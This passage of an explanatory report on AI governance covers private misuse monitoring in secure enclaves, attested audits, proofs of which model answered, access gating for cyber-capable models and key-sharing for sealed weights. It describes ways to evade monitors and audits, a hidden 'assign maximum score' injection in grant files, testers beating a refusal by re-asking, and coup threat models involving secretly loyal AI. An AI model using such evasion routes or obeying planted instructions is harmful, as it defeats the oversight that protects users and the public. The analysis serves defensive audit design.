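|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1,000,000 |
| 5, from one account | 32 to 1,000,000 |
| 20, from all four accounts | About even |

Real questions overlap, so each adds less evidence than in this example. But the example shows why even a very good classifier needs to track results across questions. About half of the people with such a record would be innocent, so it should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic ban.

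At a minimum, the monitor would need to store a score for each account. In this example, it could add one point per question and raise an alarm at twenty. But each account has only five points, and the monitor can't add the scores together unless it can link the accounts. To link them, it might need to store a payment card, an employer or an internet address. It would also need to check whether the questions concern the same target, since four programmers at one company may be working on four different problems.

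A memory with those details reveals much more than a score, but it still doesn't explain the alarm. A reviewer would need the original questions to tell whether the project was an authorised security test, and so would anyone rechecking old evidence with an improved classifier.

The anonymous tokens described earlier make misuse harder to detect, because they are designed to prevent anyone from linking a person's requests. A compromise would be a credential that gives each person one pseudonym per month, readable only inside the TEE. The monitor could then link a person's accounts without learning their name, although it would lose the link at the end of the month.

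The TEE must also keep an encrypted copy of this memory elsewhere, and who can open that copy depends on who controls the key.

| Where the record is | Who can open it | Which of the twenty questions a monitor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, under zero data retention | Nobody | One at a time |
| The provider's storage | The provider's software and approved reviewers | All twenty, if the provider still has them |
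| The customer's storage, under the customer's keys | The provider's scanning software, while the customer allows it | Those from that customer's accounts |
| Any storage, under a key released only to the approved monitor | The monitor, and any later version that the key-release policy accepts | All twenty, if the monitor can link the accounts |

The last arrangement offers the best combination of detection and privacy, but only if somebody guards the policy for approving new versions of the monitor. Each new version has to be able to read the old memory, or every update would erase the evidence. As with sealed weights, anyone who can approve a new version on their own can therefore export everything.

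The provider could let an update get the key only if it, a customer representative and an outside body all consent. It could also encrypt each day's records with a separate key and have the TEE destroy that key after 30 days. Any leftover copies of those records would be unreadable, and a later change of policy would expose at most a month of questions.

### The same monitor as a tool of surveillance

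Gloria Z made the case for private monitoring in a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The views in the post are not necessarily MIRI's. Gloria Z starts from the premise that an agreement to restrict dangerous AI needs some method of verification, but warns that verification could lead to mass surveillance, one of the worst ways AI governance could fail.

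Under the proposed solution, an auditor would confirm that every query passes through the agreed filters, without seeing the queries or collecting the conversations. AI companies already have commercial reasons to build private services, so governments could add their requirements to existing systems instead of forcing companies to build new ones. The same method could also help outsiders check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

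A monitor that looks for bomb-making can also look for political dissent. The five-bit limit doesn't help much, because one bit is enough to report whether a user criticised the government, and police can identify the user if the alarm names the account. The privacy of the system therefore depends far more on what the monitor looks for than on how much it can send.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can make a change in a monitor's purpose visible. If the company publishes every version of the software and users' devices connect only to published versions, a government can't secretly use a different monitor on one journalist. Gloria Z calls this property "non-targetability". It is an advantage over a database of readable conversations, which an official can search for a new purpose without changing any software that users can check.

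The advantage is easily lost if the measurement leaves out some settings. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed this danger. For example, a monitor might load its list of forbidden subjects from a separate file after it starts. If the measurement doesn't cover that file, somebody could add "labour unions" to the list and every attestation would still look correct.

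A government that secretly controlled a chip maker could also defeat the check by forging attestations. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with the approach is that hardware is hard to audit.

Even a perfect TEE doesn't determine who chooses which subjects are forbidden. A company may reasonably want to keep its detection rules secret from criminals, but then the public can't tell whether they cover anything besides misuse. Independent inspectors could read the rules in confidence and sign each version they approve, and the key-release policy could require their signatures. This would work in countries where inspectors can safely refuse to sign. Elsewhere, the government could openly require a political filter, and attestation would only prove to users that the filter was running.

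Private monitoring is therefore a good option where the provider would otherwise keep readable records, since the monitor can look for the same patterns while exposing much less. The case is weaker where there would otherwise be no monitoring, because adding a monitor to a service like Cohere's would create a new channel for reporting on users. The risk that this channel is abused probably outweighs the benefit for a model that can only summarise documents, but it seems worth taking for a model that can carry out a cyberattack, if the monitor is narrow, its categories are published and outsiders approve every change.

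## Proving to an auditor which model is running

If outsiders approve each change to a model or its monitor, they also need to check that the approved version is the one in use. They can't tell from the answers, since a cheaper model's answers often look just as good.

### Which model, how it behaves and who used it

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records, and a regulator sends an auditor. She may want to check which weights and instructions produced a particular summary. She may want to know how the system behaves in tests, for instance how often it leaves out an allergy. Or she may want to know who has used it and for what, such as whether staff have used it on the records of patients who never agreed to this.

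Attestation directly supports claims about a model's weights and instructions. Allen and colleagues call this kind of assurance computational integrity, meaning evidence that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. A claim about behaviour still requires a test, and attestation can then show which model was tested and that nobody changed the score. Attestation gives no information about past users unless the measured software keeps records.

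### An attested audit, step by step

The provider doesn't want to give the auditor its weights, and she doesn't want to reveal her test questions because the provider could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE so that both the weights and the questions stay private.

1. The TEE starts from a published software image and creates a pair of keys. It publishes an attestation that contains the measurement of the image and the public key.
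2. The provider and the auditor check the attestation. The provider then encrypts the weights so that only the TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring code.
3. The TEE decrypts and hashes all of this material. It runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model and the scoring code from interfering with the rest of the software.
4. The TEE signs a statement that contains the hashes and the score, and publishes it in a public log.
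5. Later, a user connects to a machine that serves the model in another TEE. This machine hashes the weights it has received and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log.
6. The machine returns each answer with a signed statement that links the model, its score, the prompt and the answer. The user can show this statement to a regulator if the audit turns out to have missed something.

The scoring code has access to the unencrypted weights, so a dishonest auditor might try to smuggle them out in the result. The design therefore lets the code output only one aggregated result. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry only about nine bits (log₂ 501 ≈ 9), while the weights in the experiment below are about 32 billion bits.

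Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on CPUs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. They compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summaries and toxic conversations (ToxicChat).

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
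|---|---|---|---|
| CPU with a TEE, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| CPU without a TEE, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without a TEE, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Based on the paper's table, an attested audit costs about 48 times as much as one on a GPU. The paper gives the figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for a CPU without a TEE. The TEE roughly doubles the cost, and the rest of the increase comes from using a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on GPUs that support confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid's later measurements on such GPUs suggest it could be much lower still. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to attested audits.

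Compression is a bigger worry, because a provider that shrinks a model to fit it into a TEE gets a score for the smaller version. The TEE can compress the model itself and attest that the small model came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues consider this enough to treat the score as a valid approximation of the large model's. But the compressed model did noticeably worse on MMLU, although part of the gap may come from its shorter context. Compression could also change which dangerous requests a model refuses, so an auditor should test the version that users will get.

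The score is only as trustworthy as the TEE, since anyone who can forge an attestation can forge a score. The auditor could repeat the test on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each user can choose which result to believe, but this gives an attacker more places to steal the weights and test questions.

### Checking a decision about a grant

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) adapts the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and its scoring rules secret so applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency applied the declared rules to the whole application.

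In Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes hashes of the approved model, rules and instructions. For each application, the TEE signs a bundle containing the measurement of what it loaded, the time, the model's evaluation, and hashes of the original file and the text the model read. An auditor can compare the bundle with the published hashes and the applicant's file.

The model reads a cleaned version of the original file because applicants may hide instructions in it, such as "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page. Software removes hidden text and records anything suspicious. This software runs outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat the cleaning and check that she gets the same hash. Otherwise the agency could remove an applicant's best paragraph without being detected.

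Bicakci's paper presents a design without measurements and claims only that the approved model processed the right text, not that the evaluation was fair. A single bundle also doesn't prove that the agency evaluated the application only once. Since a model's scores can vary from run to run, the agency could evaluate an application five times and keep the lowest score. To prevent this, the TEE could number every run, and the agency could be required to account for every number. A human panel makes the final decision, which limits the harm from one bad score.

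### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference doesn't need a TEE. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that the committed weights produced a particular answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it, because random tests expose errors. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a matrix multiplication this way. Suppose the weights W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the inputs X have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest provider claims the last number is 51.

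The checker picks a random column, say (1, 3). She multiplies X by it to get (23, 31), then multiplies W by the result to get (85, 193). Multiplying the provider's claimed product by the same column gives (85, 196), so the provider has made a mistake or cheated. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. It requires her to have W, whereas a zero-knowledge proof applies random checks to committed values and covers every step of the model.

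Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a research prototype that the company released on 2 November. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents another new system, which proves an entire reply, including where it stops and any random word choices. The table gives Solberg's comparison of the two with zkLLM, a 2024 system.

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Hides the weights |
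|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 requests of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the chips differ and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, but progress has clearly been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model as FlashProve. FlashProve, at about 110 tokens per second, takes about nine seconds.

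A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). By default, the proof covers only one generated token, though an optional, looser check covers the whole reply. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. Because Sable is not zero-knowledge, about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Solberg recommends it for auditing openly published models.

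Most of the computation goes into creating the proofs. FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much as Solberg's own software for running the model, which comes to 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. An auditor could reduce this by requesting proofs only for answers she picks at random after the provider has sent them. Proving one answer in a thousand with FlashProve would add roughly 7 to 9.5 per cent to the GPU time. A provider that substituted another model in 1 per cent of its answers would almost certainly fail one of the first thousand checks.

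Such a proof would work only if the provider served a version of the model that the proof system can handle. FlashProve and Sable both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. They do this because ordinary inference rounds its results differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles at once, and a tiny difference can change one word and then every word after it.

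FlashProve's version prefers a different token from the ordinary model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one test. If these differences were independent, the chance that a 100-token reply would match throughout would be

0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or less than one in a thousand. It is therefore unsurprising that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position, as reported by Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An honest provider that serves the ordinary model would fail the exact check too, so failing it isn't evidence of fraud. FlashProve's looser check tolerates such differences, but gives a weaker assurance.

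A whole-number model may be good enough for many customers. Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU. But FlashProve covers at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so it can't yet handle a long conversation.

Some researchers save time by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random selection of a model's layers, and its method worked on a 70-billion-weight model, though only in a single run. If the auditor checks eight of a model's 80 layers, a provider that altered one layer goes undetected nine times in ten, but a provider that replaced the entire model would fail the check on any layer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, and committing to the whole calculation takes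 about 6. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from the same kind of model, Llama-2-7B.

### Spotting a substitute from its answers

Statistical checks take less computation than proofs but can be wrong. In *TOPLOC*, a 2025 method, the provider sends a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A checker who has the weights can repeat the calculation and compare the results. *TOPLOC* reports no false alarms and no missed changes in its tests. The method requires the provider's cooperation.

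*API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text of the answers. The auditor runs the claimed model on her own machine and measures how surprising each answer is to it. For every token, she calculates the surprisal s, which is high if the model considered that token unlikely. She subtracts the average surprisal H that the model's own choices would have, and divides the total by its usual spread:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

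where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token.

Suppose a model picks a common word 90 per cent of the time and a rare word 10 per cent of the time. In a 30-word answer, it should use about three rare words, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 1.64. An answer with nine rare words scores (9 − 3) / 1.64 ≈ 3.7. *API-TAIL* counts any answer that scores above 3 as suspicious.

An honest provider may also have changed a setting that makes all its answers more varied. *API-TAIL* first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look odd. It flags a provider only if there are more of these than honest providers would normally produce under various settings.

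The researchers tested *API-TAIL* on 26 apparently honest services that offered one of two open models. For each service, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. The researchers also simulated providers that secretly used another model for a tenth of their answers. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, it caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings.

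Under ordinary user settings in one of the others, it never detected an older Qwen model served from the developer's own platform when that model supplied a tenth of the answers, even with 400 requests. But it detected the same older model served by another company 69 per cent of the time with 200 requests. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that nobody has substituted a closely related model.

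Repeated audits also make a false alarm more likely. If each audit independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest provider audited monthly has a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. A suspicious result should therefore lead to a closer investigation before any penalty. By comparison, Solberg calculates an error of about 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable's proofs, so the chance that a false proof passes is negligible if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

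The hospital couldn't use *API-TAIL* on a closed model because it doesn't have the weights. The model's provider has them and could use the method to check whether resellers are really offering its model. A dishonest reseller that recognised the test could use the genuine model only for the tester's requests, so the provider should make those requests look like an ordinary customer's.

### New instructions around an approved model

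The hospital's assistant might pass its tests and then receive a new standing instruction to keep every summary under 50 words. Its weights and their hash would stay the same, but it might now leave out the allergy. Safeguards can also change without changing the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and if they use identical weights, a hash of the weights can't show an auditor which one is running.

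The measurement therefore has to cover everything that affects the answers, including standing instructions, safety classifiers and sampling settings. Bicakci's design includes the instructions and scoring rules. Gloria Z warns that if the hashing method doesn't properly specify the order of the weights, two models that behave very differently could have the same hash.

If the measurement includes the instructions, every edit to them makes the old audit outdated. The TEE could rerun the auditor's test after each change and publish a new score automatically, which would take little compute for a few hundred questions. Even then, the test wouldn't cover instructions that users write or documents that the model finds online.

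Hidden instructions are also a problem for zero-knowledge proofs, because they are part of the model's input and a user who can't see the whole input can't check an ordinary proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove answers from ordinary serving software without revealing these instructions. The claim needs independent confirmation, since it comes from a single-author preprint and Song acknowledges that part of the zero-knowledge argument is still open.

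### Source code that the auditor cannot rebuild

To find out what a measured program does, an auditor needs its source code and a reproducible build, so that she can compile the code herself and get the hash that the TEE reports. Ordinary builds often produce a different hash, for example because the build process inserts the date or downloads a newer version of a library. Engineers can fix this by specifying the compiler and every library by its hash, but Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still not the norm. It may be especially hard to achieve for the software that runs AI models, which is complicated and often secret.

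If the auditor can't reproduce the file, an independent service could compile the code and sign a statement that links the source to the compiled file. GitHub, a code-sharing site, offers such a service. The auditor then has to trust GitHub, which would not be independent if she were auditing its owner, Microsoft.

A provider that wants to keep its code secret could let the auditor read and compile it on the provider's premises, and publish only the hash. The public would then have to trust the auditor's judgement, but not the provider's. If nobody outside the company may see the code, attestation proves only that the program running is the same as before. That is still useful if the auditor has tested the program, although her tests would probably miss a hidden function triggered by a rare phrase.

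A proof of inference avoids much of this problem because it is about the answer, regardless of what software the provider used to compute it. The auditor only has to trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve comes with two such programs, a fast one and a slow one written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the fast code describe exactly the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

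### Records of use

To learn who used the model and for what, the auditor needs records that the operator can't alter. Gloria Z suggests that the software in the TEE record details of every run and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. Each entry in such a log can include a hash of the previous one, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. The records could be used for surveillance, so they should contain only what the audit requires.

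The auditor can pick entries at random and have a second TEE repeat the computations. If 1 per cent of the entries are false and she checks 300, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Checking log entries can't reveal use that the operator never recorded. The operator could run the same model without logging on a second virtual machine, and the attestation from the first would still look correct. Even a small amount of unrecorded use may matter. Gloria Z estimates that 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Electricity and network traffic meters might expose the hidden work, but they would have to be very precise to detect 1 per cent.

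Sealed weights make unrecorded use harder, because the key-release service can withhold the key from any machine whose software doesn't keep records. This works only if nobody has a readable copy of the weights, so it is a better check on a customer than on the provider.

### When the auditor needs the weights

An auditor can't learn everything she needs from a model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors should be able to examine the weights and internal calculations too, so they can search for failures more effectively and test whether a little extra training removes the safeguards. It says they should also see how the developer trained and tested the model.

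An attested audit could include some of this work. For example, the auditor could send the TEE a program that retrains a copy of the model, tests it and returns a score. Open-ended research is harder because the auditor may need to examine thousands of internal values before deciding what to try next, and each result reveals something about the weights.

The provider could limit how much information leaves the TEE to, say, one megabyte a day. The compressed Llama model in Schnabl and colleagues' experiment is about 4 gigabytes, so exporting it at that rate would take about 11 years, and larger models would take much longer. The auditor could receive quite detailed results without being able to copy the model, though even a short file could reveal a trade secret such as the model's design.

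An auditor who works inside the company could study the weights on the company's machines, so the results wouldn't have to leave the building. She would still need to confirm that the company had shown her the model its customers use. Attestation could confirm this if the machines that serve customers reported the same hash as the model she was studying.

European law gives inspectors a right of access but doesn't settle how that right applies to sealed models. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or TEEs, but running the Commission's own test program inside a TEE seems to fit this wording.

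A provider that has sealed a model against its own staff may be unable to give an inspector readable weights. It could still let the inspector's software run in the TEE by adding the software's measurement to the key-release policy. The provider should decide before any inspection who can approve that software and how much information it may send out.

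## Whether access controls concentrate or spread the use of AI

Whether access controls narrow or widen the use of AI depends mostly on who holds the keys and what those people would have done without the controls. An inspector can check how a provider runs a model, but somebody still has to decide who gets to use it. A provider can use the same controls to keep its best model for a few approved customers or to install a model in places where it would never send unencrypted weights.

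### The case for gated use

Gated use means a provider answers only the people and organisations it has approved. The argument for it depends on four claims: some capabilities do serious harm if anyone can query them, refusing queries reduces that harm, the provider judges better than the people it excludes, and nobody can freely get an equally good model elsewhere. These claims can hold for one model and fail for another, so the argument can't justify gating AI in general.

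### How much harm a query can do

Cyberattacks are the clearest example. Developers of the Firefox browser publish the source code of a security fix before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can use the fix to find the flaw. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. That model was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's combination of some fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits.

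Defenders can use the same skills. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the Chinese model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

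The critic seems right in the short run, since a fix protects people only after they install it. But benchmarks may exaggerate the danger to well-run networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The claim of serious harm is therefore strongest for systems whose owners are slow to repair them. Some of that harm can be avoided without restricting access to models. For instance, Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

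### Whether refusing helps

An attacker whom the provider refuses can steal a key, borrow an account or buy access from a reseller, while an honest defender who is refused may go without. Access controls can block many defenders, which weakens the usual argument that the controls are worth having even if some attackers get past them. That argument holds when controls rarely block legitimate users.

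Let H be the harm that attackers would do with a model open to everyone, and B the harm that defenders would prevent with it. If a gate stops a share a of the attackers' use and a share d of the defenders' use, it reduces harm overall only if

a × H > d × B

Suppose that attackers with access to a model would do 100 units of harm (H) and defenders with access would provide 150 units of protection (B). An access control that stops 80 per cent of attackers and 20 per cent of defenders prevents 80 units of harm and gives up 30 units of protection, so it is well worth having. If the rest of the attackers have stolen keys and half of the defenders lack the required documents, the control might stop only 30 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders. It would then prevent 30 units of harm and give up 75 units of protection. Switching the model off for everybody, as Anthropic did in June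 2026, prevents all 100 units of harm and gives up all 150 units of protection.

Nobody knows the real values of H and B, but a gatekeeper can improve a and d by checking identities well and admitting defenders quickly. A gatekeeper also has an advantage over a developer that relies on training a model to decline, because someone without an account can't keep repeating a request until the model complies. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable Chinese model, occasionally declined a cyber task, AISI's testers got round the refusal by asking again a few times.

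### Who is fit to choose

In June 2026, the US government approved a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. John Coleman, a lawyer at a free speech organisation, objected that no one knew how the government had picked them or why it had excluded everyone else, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

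Two months earlier, when Anthropic itself had picked the users of Mythos Preview, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made the opposite complaint. He found it deeply concerning that technology companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Both complaints have some force, since a government may favour its political friends, a company may favour its best customers, and both know less about a hospital's needs than the hospital does.

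But the claim about judgement only has to be that a gatekeeper does better than admitting everyone. An honest hospital knows better than any official that it is honest, but a criminal would also claim to be honest, so someone other than the applicant has to check.

A list of famous companies probably passes that test, but it leaves out almost every small organisation, including rural hospitals and water companies that may have old software and nobody to repair it. The gatekeeper would have a stronger claim to good judgement if it published its criteria, gave reasons for refusals and let applicants appeal to somebody else.

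### Free models a few months behind

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best openly published models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months.

For an access control meant to prevent cyberattacks, open models' lag in cyber skills matters more. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put this lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the newer figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

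Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that gating no longer serves a purpose. He cites a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He interprets it to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful offensive capabilities away from malicious users.

Open models don't give users the same capabilities as the strongest closed models, which are several months ahead. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to Aspen Digital, CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, and placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models.

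It is hard to predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, so a seven-month lag would put an open equivalent around November. But Mythos Preview was itself about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stay seven months behind the trend, they won't catch up until about June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

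The fourth claim is therefore true for some months at a time, and restricting access works as a delay. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed model can act before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. The delay is valuable only if enough defenders have access and use it. Once an equally capable model is free to download, attackers can use that instead, and the restriction mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules. Whoever controls access should then open the closed model to more people or find a new reason to restrict it.

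Price will not deter attackers for long either. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Large open models still need expensive machines, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Governments could lengthen the delay by restricting open models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks doesn't cover them so far. China may act first. *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column in Business Standard, says that China's Ministry of Commerce has met technology companies to discuss limits on the country's best models, including export bans. GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi are all Chinese, so a Chinese ban might do more to preserve the lead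 of closed models than another American order to Anthropic. It would also leave the strongest models with companies that answer to either the American or the Chinese government.

### Keeping the strongest models for insiders

Whoever controls access to an AI model can deny it to everyone else and still use it themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes the most serious danger this creates, which is a coup carried out with the help of AI. People who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group would need far fewer willing people. The paper identifies three risk factors: AI systems that are loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help with a coup.

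Access controls most directly affect whether a small group can have exclusive access to a model. Suppose a few executives or officials kept to themselves a model far better at cyberattacks than anything available outside. The courts, the press and rival companies would have no comparable model to help them detect an attack or defend themselves. If the insiders also had a private service that kept no records, even their own colleagues might not learn what they had asked.

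Nothing in 2026 came close to this. More than a hundred organisations could use Mythos 5, and a six-month lead in cyber skills is not enough to take over a country. But events that year showed how easily a gatekeeper can leave out an ally.

In April, Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as the core users of Mythos Preview and gave access to another 40 organisations. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about the model. The UK's AISI had been able to test the model, but The Decoder reports that Germany's agency had not.

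By September, AISI also lacked access to a new model. Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to it for testing before release, although similar American organisations got access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

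Business Standard raises the same suspicion from India. It claims that most recent trade restrictions imposed in the name of security were meant to protect domestic business, though it concedes that it may be too soon to say this of AI. The risk of leaks could explain why Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 from companies it doesn't know. It is a weaker explanation for excluding a government institute that had tested Anthropic's earlier models and, only a week before, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had not explained its decision when ITPro published, so the cause may have been something ordinary, such as a tight schedule. Whatever the cause, the British government could only complain, because it had no key to the model.

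A good safeguard against exclusive access is to give the same model to institutions that can check one another. For instance, a law could require a government that uses a restricted model for cyber operations to give its parliament's auditors and an allied country's testing institute access to the same version. The few additional users might leak something, but their access makes abuse of the model much harder to hide.

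### Places that would otherwise get nothing

Suppose a hospital wants to use a leading model but the law forbids it to send patients' records abroad. Without sealed weights, the provider can either give the hospital a readable copy or refuse, and it will refuse if the model is valuable enough. With sealed weights, the provider can let the hospital run the model on site, so the records stay in the building. A bank with confidential trades or a ministry with classified files could benefit in the same way.

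Sealing clearly benefits a customer that would otherwise get no model, but leaves one that would otherwise get open weights worse off. AISI explains that people can adapt an open model to their own tasks, study its weights, and rely on it to stay available because no provider can change or withdraw it. The hospital's sealed model offers privacy, but the provider still controls most of these other benefits. Sealing therefore spreads AI if it leads companies that keep their weights private to serve more places, but concentrates AI if it leads companies to withhold weights they would otherwise have published.

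The companies with the strongest models already keep them closed, so access controls are more likely to widen the use of those models than to narrow it. The wider access will go mainly to organisations that can afford a protected server. It won't extend to hostile states, because providers can't trust today's hardware to protect the weights from them.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that hardware-enforced rules could also give more states access to AI and some say over its development. A leading state might share a model more willingly if the receiving state's chips could not run it for forbidden purposes. The receiving state would have more reason to rely on the model if the leading state couldn't change the rules on its own.

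### Who could hold the keys

The table compares the main candidates for controlling when a sealed model may start.

| Key-holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knows the model well and can react quickly | May favour its own staff, partners and profits |
| Customer | Nobody else can cut it off | Nobody else can stop it from misusing or copying the model |
| Provider's home state | Has intelligence about threats and can enforce the law | May favour its own companies; foreign customers have no vote |
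| Chip maker | Can apply one rule to every provider's models | Could stop every provider's models at once |
| Several parties under threshold control | No party can open the model alone | Parties may deadlock or collude |

The chip maker is easy to overlook because it usually has no interest in who uses a model or what they ask it. But if NVIDIA revoked the certificates of every chip in one country, sealed models from all providers that check those certificates would fail to restart there. Because NVIDIA is an American company, giving it the deciding key would also give the US government considerable influence over that key.

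A customer with sole control of the decryption key is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded open weights. That may be acceptable for a model that summarises medical records, but a provider could hardly agree to it for one that can attack a power grid. For a model that is both dangerous and widely useful, dividing the key among several parties looks better than trusting any one of them with it.

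### Three of five or four of five

Suppose an American company installs a sealed model for a Canadian hospital network. Five parties each hold one share of the key: the company, the hospital network, an American regulator, a Canadian government institute and a medical charity. The company has destroyed its readable copy of the weights.

If opening the model takes three shares, any three parties can start it and any three can block it by refusing. If it takes four, any two can block it. The table shows how some disagreements would end.

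| Willing to open | Refusing | Three shares needed | Four shares needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, customer, regulator | Foreign partner, civil body | Opens | Blocked |
| Customer, foreign partner, civil body | Provider, regulator | Opens | Blocked |
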